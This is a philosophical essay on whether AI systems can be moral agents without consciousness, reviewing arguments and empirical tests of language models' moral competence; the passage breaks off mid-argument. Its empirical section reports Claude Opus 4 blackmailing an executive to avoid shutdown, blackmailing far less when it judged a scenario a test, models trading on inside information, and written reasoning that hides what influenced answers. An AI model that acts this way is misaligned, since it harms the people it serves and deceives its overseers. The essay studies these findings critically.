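Several philosophers argue that no machine of the present kind could act for moral reasons because no such machine is conscious. They mean phenomenal consciousness, which is the having of experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the one who has them. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives what he takes to be the standard account of moral agency and argues that consciousness is implicit in it:

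1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and must know right from wrong.
2. To choose freely, it must deliberate and be the direct cause of what it does. To know right from wrong, it must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, see which facts bring a principle into play and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.
3. All of these capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. So nothing that lacks consciousness is a moral agent.

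A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry hasn't freely chosen what he does next. Someone who knows that killing is wrong must also recognize that pulling the trigger of a loaded gun pointed at a person's head is killing. Himma leaves open whether artificial moral agents are possible, which he thinks depends on whether a machine could be conscious.

Himma's argument depends mostly on his claim that the capacities presuppose consciousness, yet he describes them without mentioning experience. He defends the claim partly by saying that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. But that is about how others should respond to the agent afterwards. A judge might convict a man whom no sentence could make ashamed, without having to suppose that he failed to deliberate or to know what he was doing.

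Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wrote about weapons that would select and attack targets without a human decision. They have two objections to such weapons. One concerns moral judgment:

1. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules that could be applied without judgment.
2. A machine can only follow such rules.
3. So no machine can make moral judgments.

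Even philosophers who believe in moral principles tend to accept the claim about rules. John Stuart Mill, for instance, thought that human affairs were too complicated for any rule of conduct to hold without exceptions.

The claim about machines is less plausible now than it once was. Developers train a language model on examples, adjusting a huge number of numerical settings until it produces the kind of output they want, rather than giving it a list of moral rules to look up. The computer still follows exact rules of arithmetic, but those aren't moral rules, any more than the chemistry of a judge's brain is a legal code. So even if moral judgment can't be codified, this argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn it.

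The other objection would apply even to a weapon that always attacked the right targets:

1. There is a strong moral reason not to give decisions about life and death to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to favour the act, which requires something like a belief about it, or at least that it stand out to the agent in deliberation.
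3. An autonomous weapon has no such attitudes.
4. So there is a strong moral reason not to give it those decisions.

Purves and his co-authors support the first premise by imagining a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. Even if he obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, something is wrong with sending him. A sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by moral considerations, is closer to the machine. Purves and his co-authors accept that other factors could outweigh the objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

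Purves and colleagues draw a conclusion about whether to use such weapons, and it has different consequences for blame. The racist is blameworthy because he acts for a vile reason. If a machine can't act for any reason, it can't act for a vile one, and blaming it would be a mistake. Purves and colleagues also mention a counterpart of the responsibility gap, a "merit gap", in which a weapon does something admirable and there is nobody to praise.

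Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, ties reasons to feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, who give to charity and betray their friends as people do, without ever feeling empathy or guilt. They could do a great deal of good and harm, but so can hurricanes. She thinks that algorithms are something like moral zombies, and that neither are moral agents:

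1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself by moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

People call machines autonomous in senses that have little to do with morality, so Véliz examines the first premise by going through eight meanings of the word that Arpaly had distinguished. A tornado operates without human help, and a chess computer in a way thinks for itself, but that doesn't make either a candidate for moral agency. Only governing oneself and responding to reasons seem relevant to her.

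Véliz's example is a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. She says the woman's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot has no desires and no idea what it is like for your arms to ache. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons; one can only program it. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2021, because users routinely get chatbots to do something different by arguing with them in ordinary English. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input, but an argument is an input to a person too, so she needs her claim that "entities that do not feel cannot value" to explain the difference.

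### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks the reader to imagine philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, because none of the four main capacities a moral agent needs requires phenomenal consciousness.

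The robot may still have what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs that, but she claims that something could be a moral agent without ever having had an experience. This is a stronger claim than that people sometimes act well without noticing their reasons, as Huck does.

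On the usual view, which descends from Davidson, an intentional action is an event with the right causal connection to beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to have it. The popular theories of belief, which identify beliefs with internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, are all consistent with this.

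Desire is harder to separate from feeling, since wanting often feels like something. But someone can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any special feeling. The most popular account defines desire by its role in producing action. Some philosophers define it by pleasure instead, but Semler replies that if getting what one wants causes the pleasure, then the pleasure is not the desire itself. Intentions seem easier to separate from feeling than desires, because intending something is largely having a plan.

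A critic could object that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. John Searle thought that an unconscious state counts as a thought only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. If he was right, Kaitlyn's belief, which has no feeling attached, is weak evidence about a robot in which nothing could ever become conscious. This objection isn't specific to morality, though, because it would be a reason to doubt that the robot has any beliefs, including about where its charger is.

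The robot also needs moral concepts. Toddlers lack them, so they can act but aren't moral agents. Semler thinks having a concept takes more than producing the right word. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. She thinks an unfeeling robot could do all of this, just as people can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Pain is a harder case, but we usually think about other people's pain without feeling it ourselves. The robot would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. It could still know that those who feel pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do.

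Raffaele Rodogno argues that someone without moral emotions would miss an essential part of what "wrong" means. He compares them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light reflected by whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but he thinks she can't grasp the connection between colours and moods, which depends on how colours look. Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and she might even work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood, so it would be odd to say she has no concept of red.

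### Responding to reasons and understanding them

An agent can have moral concepts without acting on them, so Semler next considers responsiveness to moral reasons. She divides it into noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an act, and adjusting one's actions accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will injure nobody. He might notice that the injury matters morally but not treat it as a reason against the short way. Or he might know that pain counts against an act but fail to notice when someone is in pain because he is bad at reading faces.

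An unfeeling robot could learn that someone is in pain by reading a description or monitoring her nervous system. It could count the pain against an act, and it could change its mind when it learned new facts. For example, if it were dividing money between two people and found out that one had stolen from the other, it could divide the money differently.

Véliz thinks an agent must also "feel the pull" of reasons to respond to them. Semler accepts that people usually do, and that the feeling helps them decide quickly and well. But she argues that if we found out someone's moral decisions had changed sensibly with the circumstances without any influence from feelings, we wouldn't conclude that the person had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also lead people to decide badly, as fear does with soldiers. In reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, she says that if morality can't be codified,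 that is a problem with programming robots by rules and has nothing to do with whether they are conscious.

The last capacity is moral understanding. An agent that looked up each case in a rulebook might respond correctly without knowing why the rules were right. Semler uses Hills's six abilities to say what such an agent would lack, and points out that they are all abilities to reason. She also discusses Paulina Sliwa's objection that understanding is different from being able to articulate it. Sliwa thinks feelings give people a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong, but she allows that there are other ways to grasp it. That is enough for Semler's argument, since the robot doesn't need the fullest possible understanding.

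Elisa Aaltola uses psychopaths to argue that moral agency depends on empathy, in the sense of sharing what others feel. Psychopaths, she says, are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling. Semler has two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway, or they may fail to be moral agents because of their many other problems with governing themselves rationally.

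She also doubts that people understand someone else's suffering by extrapolating from their own. Mel has been sad, but someone with depression could fairly object if Mel claimed on that basis to know what depression is like. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can see that it is wrong to make one suffer.

Even an agent with all four capacities might lack any motive to be good. People often help others because it feels good or because they would feel guilty otherwise, and Véliz thinks we care because we imagine pleasure and pain. Semler answers that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people help simply because it is right, moral motivation doesn't always depend on wanting to have or avoid a feeling. Her robot could want other people to be well off. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it wouldn't enjoy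 having its own desires satisfied.

That reply is less effective against the idea that caring about someone consists partly in feeling something than against the idea that people are good only for the sake of the feeling. A father who rushes into a burning house for his daughter isn't seeking a pleasant experience, but it would be strange to say that he cares about her and feels nothing. To answer this objection, Semler has to rely on her earlier account of desire as whatever plays the right role in producing action.

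### Where a sceptic should press

I think a sceptic should attack the step about moral understanding. Semler admits that her argument is partly speculative here, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. Everyone in her examples has felt something. Mel has never been depressed, but she has been unhappy, and Véliz could say that moral understanding begins with this small amount of experience. Semler replies that anyone who holds this view must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain helps with the rest of morality.

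Hills's example of Eleanor suggests an answer to the first demand. A robot that has never felt anything has to rely on other people's word that pain is bad, as Eleanor relies on her friend's word that eating meat is wrong. It might know that pain is bad without understanding why. Semler could say that the robot has an explanation, which is that people in pain desperately want it to stop. But people also desperately want their football team to win, and the two desires don't matter equally. Somebody who has been badly burned has a reason for ranking pain above football that doesn't depend on anybody's word.

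This seems to me the sceptic's best argument, though it isn't decisive. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and few people could say why pain is bad beyond pointing out how it feels. The argument also covers only part of morality. If an agent lies to a customer about a refund, the lie is wrong at least partly because it deceives him, and it isn't obvious that one must have been in pain to understand deception. An unfeeling agent might understand fraud reasonably well but cruelty badly, which would matter for deciding what to hold it accountable for.

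A sceptic could instead deny that acting for moral reasons is enough for responsibility. Semler concedes that she won't persuade those who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as Strawson did. But they would have to argue for that view, which doesn't follow from the claim that the robot didn't know what it was doing.

### Corporations and their members

People already blame some agents that aren't conscious. When a company hides a defect in its cars, the public blames the company as well as its managers, though few people think the company is conscious. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this practice in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about what is at stake and has enough control to choose.

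Pettit showed that a group's judgments are more than its members' judgments added together, using an example of three employees who own a firm and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they could bear the loss of pay.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Could we bear the loss? | Should we give up the rise? |
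|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three members of a firm vote on the reasons for buying a device and let the conclusion follow, the firm can end up buying it although all three think it shouldn't. If they voted on the conclusion in the same case, the firm would reject the device while accepting every reason for buying it. A group that wants to be consistent over time will sometimes have to hold views that its members don't, and List and Pettit take this as evidence that such a group is an agent in its own right.

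Semler raises the objection that a firm is full of conscious people, some of whom can imagine what an electric shock is like and speak up about it. The example therefore shows that the agent we hold responsible needn't be conscious itself, but not that we could do without consciousness altogether. Semler deliberately avoids relying on corporations, which seems wise. Conscious people wrote most of the text a language model learned from, but they aren't its members and can't stop it in the middle of a decision, as an employee might stop a board meeting.

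### Moral agency without responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid the argument about consciousness by defining moral agency by what an observer can see. They say that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features the observer chooses to look at. At that level, an agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt), and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it operates).

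One example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each box represents one of about 300 positions on the board, and the coloured beads in it represent the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to choose each move. After a loss he removes the beads he picked, and after a win he adds more of the same colours, so Menace gradually stops losing.

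If you watch a single game, you can't see Menace learn, so it doesn't count as adaptable. If you watch a whole tournament, you can see it improve, and it counts as an agent. If you can also look inside the boxes, you see a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and it no longer counts as an agent. A language model might similarly seem to adapt during a long conversation, while an engineer sees fixed numerical settings applied to a growing text.

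Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as one that can do moral good or evil. To judge its conduct, they use a function f to combine observed quantities, x₁ to xₙ, into a single number, which they compare with a tolerance, T, that people choose. The agent is morally good if f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ T at all times, and evil if f ever exceeds T. For an email filter, f could be the proportion of messages it puts in the wrong place. For a thermostat in a hospital ward, f could measure how far the patients' well-being is from the level the hospital wants.

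Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers through a security camera. One cures a patient and the other kills one, and both adapt to what happens around them. One carer is a machine, but we can't tell which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if we would call the human a moral agent on this evidence, we should call the machine one too.

Suppose that the machine killed the patient with an overdose. Somebody may have put the wrong label on the bottle, the machine may have skipped a check that it knew it should make, or it may have wanted to free the bed. The camera shows the same dose and the same death in each case. Floridi and Sanders can say that the machine was the source of the harm and that it crossed the threshold, and they also discuss how to deal with bad machines. Their approach has the advantage that the hospital can take the machine off the ward before anybody has a theory of machine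 minds. But blame depends on whether the machine had a full excuse, was careless or meant to kill, and these cases are indistinguishable at this level.

"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" calls an agent "accountable" for whatever good or evil it causes, and says that intentions matter to the separate question of responsibility. Oedipus was the source of his father's death without being to blame for it, and a rescue dog can do good without being responsible for anything. The paper agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software. Nothing in its argument shows that anyone may blame an agent that is accountable in this sense.

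Their use of the term "moral agent" is also unusual. On what Brey (2014) calls the standard conception, moral agents can reason about right and wrong, and others hold them accountable for what they do, so only rational adult humans qualify. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that if a program can't alter the table of instructions that controls it, then from the designer's point of view it isn't a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. A user who can't see the table might think otherwise, but it would be strange if hiding it from her reduced the designer's responsibility.

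Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them, which leaves room for something between a source of harm and a fully responsible agent. She thinks a machine could in principle be either kind of agent. But she concluded in January 2025 that existing systems were neither, because they had no mental states and so couldn't act intentionally, and because they lacked moral understanding and didn't respond to moral reasons. Her claims about moral understanding and reasons are easier to check against what newer models do than her claim about mental states, which depends partly on which theory of belief is right.

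## Testing present language models for moral understanding

Semler reached her conclusion in January 2025, and researchers have since tested newer models for much of what she thought the older ones lacked. If a model understands why an act is wrong, its behavior should depend on the facts that make the act wrong, not on irrelevant ones. The reasons it gives should also be the ones that produced its answer. A model could meet these standards without feeling anything, but one that failed all of them would have little more claim to moral understanding than the toddler who repeats a slur he heard on the bus.

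### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026), by a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes how to test for moral competence. It defines moral performance as giving acceptable answers and moral competence as giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," one of the group, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026).

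With people, we usually infer competence from performance. If a teenager gives sensible advice about several quite different quarrels, she probably understands something about friendship. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why this inference is risky with a language model. The model may be reasoning about the quarrel or reproducing patterns from its training text, and the advice could read the same either way. The roadmap calls this the facsimile problem.

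Famous dilemmas are poor test questions because a model has probably been trained on them and on decades of commentary about them. The roadmap recommends unfamiliar cases designed to expose a model's mistakes. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his child's half-brother. A model that relied on familiar associations might condemn this as incest without assessing whether anyone had done anything wrong.

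A tester could also change one fact in a familiar case. In the usual trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If the five are already dead, pulling the lever kills one person and saves nobody, but a model that is reproducing the usual discussion will still tend to recommend pulling it. One correct answer might be luck, so the tester needs many such changes, mixed with changes that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the trolley. A model can learn its morality from other people's words, as children do, and still pass if it can apply what it learned to a case nobody has described to it.

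The roadmap names other difficulties. One is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Models are also brittle, and some have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice. Pluralism is another difficulty, because moral norms vary between cultures and professions and there may be no single answer key. Freire and colleagues add that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so it is hard to tell which of them, if any, is its own.

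Marking a model's reasoning instead of its verdict helps with some of this. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a benchmark that does so. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that philosophers wrote marking criteria for its cases, and that the best models met about 60 to 70% of them. Lazar, a philosopher whose laboratory tests models, thinks this understates their ability, because some of the criteria were ambiguous and nobody measured how well people would do. When his group asked models to write the criteria themselves, the models scored as high as 89% against the experts' versions. But a high mark for a written analysis doesn't solve the facsimile problem, since models have also been trained on a great deal of moral philosophy.

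In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) provide better evidence that a model can apply moral principles to new cases. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who judges acts by duties) and as a virtue ethicist. They then trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, by rewarding it for reasoning and choices that followed one of these frameworks. On scenarios not used in training, the model's alignment with the chosen framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, on a scale from 0 to 1.

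The model was tested on held-out scenarios, so it couldn't have been repeating answers memorised from training. But those scenarios came from the same collection as the training ones, and another model, Claude, had decided what each framework recommended, so the model may have learned to imitate Claude's idea of a utilitarian. An and Du also made the same starting model more utilitarian or more deontological depending on what they rewarded. The ability to answer in either way doesn't show whether the model holds either moral view.

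### Do verdicts follow the morally relevant facts?

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested models' consistency by placing them as agents in three scenarios, each with two defensible options. In one, a monitoring agent finds a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. In the third, a customer asks a financial company's agent what happens to his data, and the agent may answer but is supposed to refer him to the online policy.

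Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of stakes. The price of the upgrade, for example, rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also ran versions with an added fact that settled the dilemma, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak. This came to 10,500 trials for each of nine models.

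At one level of stakes, paraphrasing alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. A paraphrase would have to be careless to justify a reversal that large, though a critic might want to check that the paraphrases were morally equivalent.

The models did better when the stakes changed. Let p₁ to p₅ be the rates at which a model takes the action at the five levels, averaged over the paraphrases. Libert and colleagues compare the net change, N = |p₅ − p₁|, with the total movement, T = |p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|. Leaving aside a correction for chance, the model's score for monotonicity is N/T. A model with rates of 90, 60, 30, 10 and 5% scores 85/85, or 1. If the last rate were 40% instead, it would score 50/110, or about 0.45.

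The score was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 model-scenario pairings, but a model that never changes its behaviour also scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, as we would expect if the cost to the customer affected its decision. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended it about equally often at every price, which looks more like a failure to take the customer's potential loss into account than like firmness.

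On the question about data, six models had average rates close to 50%. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt gave opposite results about half the time, but that doesn't follow, because they averaged over the paraphrases first. A model that always disclosed the information under one wording and never did under another would also average about 50%. Its behavior would be predictable, but it would depend on the wording, which is a bad reason to disclose or withhold information.

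No model was coherent across all three scenarios. Libert and colleagues infer that language-model agents may not yet be capable of having values to align, but three scripted situations are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They also offer two explanations that fit their data equally well. A model may have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. If the second is right, it would be hard to treat any one verdict as the model's considered view, since a different phrasing might have produced the opposite verdict.

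Other work is more encouraging about whether models notice moral features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on analysing cases in stages, starting with the morally relevant features. Lazar, who took part in the study, says that human judges rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's, but that the models did worse by comparison when the experimenters added irrelevant detail. The study used only twelve cases.

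In a follow-up study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, the same group (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then repeated the request with distractions such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. On a scale where 1 means the same in meaning, the lists' average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their general content.

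However, the measure could miss a serious failure. It matches each feature with the closest one in the other list and averages the results, so a model that repeated nine features but dropped the patient's refusal of consent would still score well. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too coarse and that a model giving generic answers would look perfectly stable. They also asked the models to look for moral features, while Libert's scenarios included no such request, which may be part of why the two studies seem to disagree.

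Lazar's laboratory also tested whether models apply their own rankings consistently. The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, each describing a better outcome than the last, such as saving ten lives, then a hundred, then a thousand. When asked directly, the models ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time. The researchers then asked them to choose between each version and some unrelated good. A consistent model should choose the better versions more often. The best models met this standard 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

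### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

Many models now write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. Freire and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. An experimenter can check by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. An agent that turned down a loan because of the applicant's surname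 might likewise give a sensible explanation about his income and not mention the surname.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, so it had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

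People also confabulate reasons for their choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. We still hold people answerable, so occasional confabulation can't disqualify a machine. But when we doubt a person's explanation, we can usually compare it with years of her conduct. With a model, a better check is to rerun the case without the consideration it cited and see whether the answer changes.

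### Can a model describe its own dispositions?

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of risky economic choices. When asked afterwards to describe itself, the model used words such as "bold". Other models, trained to write code with security flaws, reported that their code was insecure. The training examples didn't describe the choices as risky or bold, or the code as insecure, so the models couldn't have copied these descriptions from them.

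In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as flats or loans, using randomly assigned weights for each attribute. They then asked the models how much each attribute mattered to their choices, which is closer to asking for a reason. The models' reports were fairly accurate, and became more so with training. It would be useful to know whether models can also accurately report how they weigh moral considerations, such as a customer's interests against an employer's.

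Models report less reliably on what is happening inside them at a given moment. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey artificially activated the representation of a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's account of itself can be evidence, but it needs checking.

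### Does conduct match stated verdicts?

Lazar distinguishes knowing which acts the reasons support from being disposed to do them. For example, a model could write an excellent essay on why blackmail is wrong and still blackmail someone. Lazar says his group has mostly studied models' knowledge.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, where each could read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of the runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it. Libert and colleagues point out that, in the same research, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of using its name affected the rate of blackmail more than removing the conflict over its goals did.

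In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. Across about 14,800 actions set in twelve cultures, the models' choices often didn't match their stated values. The choices were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of answer more than it compares stated values with behavior.

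An agent that acts against its own moral verdict may still have moral understanding. We ordinarily blame a man who knows that blackmail is wrong and does it anyway, and if a model really judged blackmail wrong, going ahead would count against it too. But the model's statement that blackmail is wrong might have no influence on what it does. To test for this, an experimenter could make the right act easier. Someone who knows better but gives in to pressure should behave better when the pressure drops. A model whose moral statements had no influence on its conduct might also respond to the pressure, but not to anything those statements mention.

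Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. Good conduct in an artificial scenario is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do outside one.

### Is sampling choosing?

The engineer Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that however well language models do on tests, they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility:

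1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, lack both.
5. So these systems aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C when it is freezing is broken, but it isn't mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only to the people who use it. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the reading's derived. He thinks the intentionality of a language model's words is also derived.

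Someone who owns a commitment can later recognise that she failed to keep it, and can stand by it or reject it. Keshet says a model may write that people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding.

His title refers to how a model produces text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), then a partly random procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore get different answers, which may look like choice, but Keshet replies that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. He is surely right, and the same would be true of a person whose decisions depended on coin tosses in her head. But developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, so randomness can't be what prevents a model from choosing.

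An experiment by Libert and colleagues shows how much sampling matters in practice. They put seven models in a scenario where the agent can trade on inside information, and ran it 300 times at each of several levels of randomness. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at the lowest level and 53.3% at a middle level, so whether it broke the law in a given run was largely luck. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every level. Their refusals must be due to whatever sets the probabilities, and Keshet still has to show that whatever sets them can't involve commitments or reasons.

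Keshet argues that language models learn statistical patterns and not meanings, because they are trained to predict the next token in human writing. He adds that they don't sample their own outputs during training. That is true of the first stage, but many developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training strengthens those that score well, as in An and Du's experiment. Keshet could object that somebody else decides the scores, but that concerns who shaped the model's values, not whether its words mean anything to it.

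Functionalists think a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, and that the right organisation would produce one in any material. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, since they care about what happens between input and output. They could cite an experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, in which Li and co-workers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. The representation affects the next move without anyone reading it, unlike the thermometer's reading, which does nothing until someone looks at it.

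Keshet would say that the board still isn't meaningful *for* the model. A functionalist would then ask what more meaning requires. If the answer is experience, the argument returns to whether moral agency needs consciousness, and Semler denies that it does. If the answer is something else, Keshet needs to say what it is and how he knows that people have it and models don't. Freire and colleagues favour caution on both sides, because internal representations that track the world don't settle whether a model understands anything.

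Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if everything they do has prior causes, provided the causes are of the right kind. Keshet says his view is consistent with this, but that models fail the compatibilist's test too, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern them. A compatibilist such as Fischer could reply that a process can be both statistical and responsive to reasons, since the first describes how it works and the second describes what would make it produce a different result.

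On that view, experiments can show whether a model responds to reasons. Claude Sonnet's fall from 96% to 2% as the price rose suggests that it does, but its 99-point swing between paraphrases suggests otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, and a model that reverses its answer when the wording changes doesn't clearly do that. A compatibilist might therefore agree with Keshet about present models but expect the conclusion to change with better training.

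### What behavioural tests can show

Good evidence shows that the best models can identify the moral features of a written case, including an unfamiliar one, and explain why they matter. This makes it hard to deny that they have something like moral concepts, at least in Semler's undemanding sense. The evidence that they respond to moral reasons when they act is mixed, since they often adjust sensibly to the stakes but a paraphrase can disrupt their responses. The evidence doesn't support treating a model's stated reasons as its real ones, or assuming that it will act on its moral judgments.

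No behavioural test can show whether a wrong matters to a model in the sense that Véliz and Keshet have in mind. If a model could do everything a morally competent agent does without feeling anything, or without its words meaning anything to it, then good behaviour can't show that it feels or means anything. Studying models' internals may help, but only given a theory of what to look for. Someone who accepts Semler's account can continue testing without settling this, while someone who accepts Véliz's will think the most important question is still open.

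An investigator who has the model and a full record of what it was given before a particular act can rerun the situation hundreds of times, changing the wording in some runs and the harm in others. Nobody can do this with a person. If an agent deleted a patient's scans, for example, the investigator can find out whether it would have kept them if the folder's label had made clear what they were.

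## Judging whether the act was the agent's own

An agent might respond to moral reasons and still have priorities that came from somebody else. Suppose the agent deleted the patient's scans because its developer had trained it to value a tidy disk above almost everything else. It would be natural to say that the deletion expressed the developer's values, not the agent's, in which case the act isn't attributable to the agent.

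People, like artificial agents, don't choose their first values. A child who grows up among thieves may think stealing is normal, yet at some point we start blaming him for what he steals. So the dispute is about whether being built differs from being brought up in a way that matters for responsibility.

### The design argument

Many arguments against responsible machines pick out something that machines lack, such as feelings. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out that roboticists have an easy answer, which is to promise it for the next generation of robots. They therefore let the imaginary robot have everything, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the ones it thinks best supported. Their argument is that this may still not be enough:

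1. An agent is responsible for an act only if it has control over the values that produced it.
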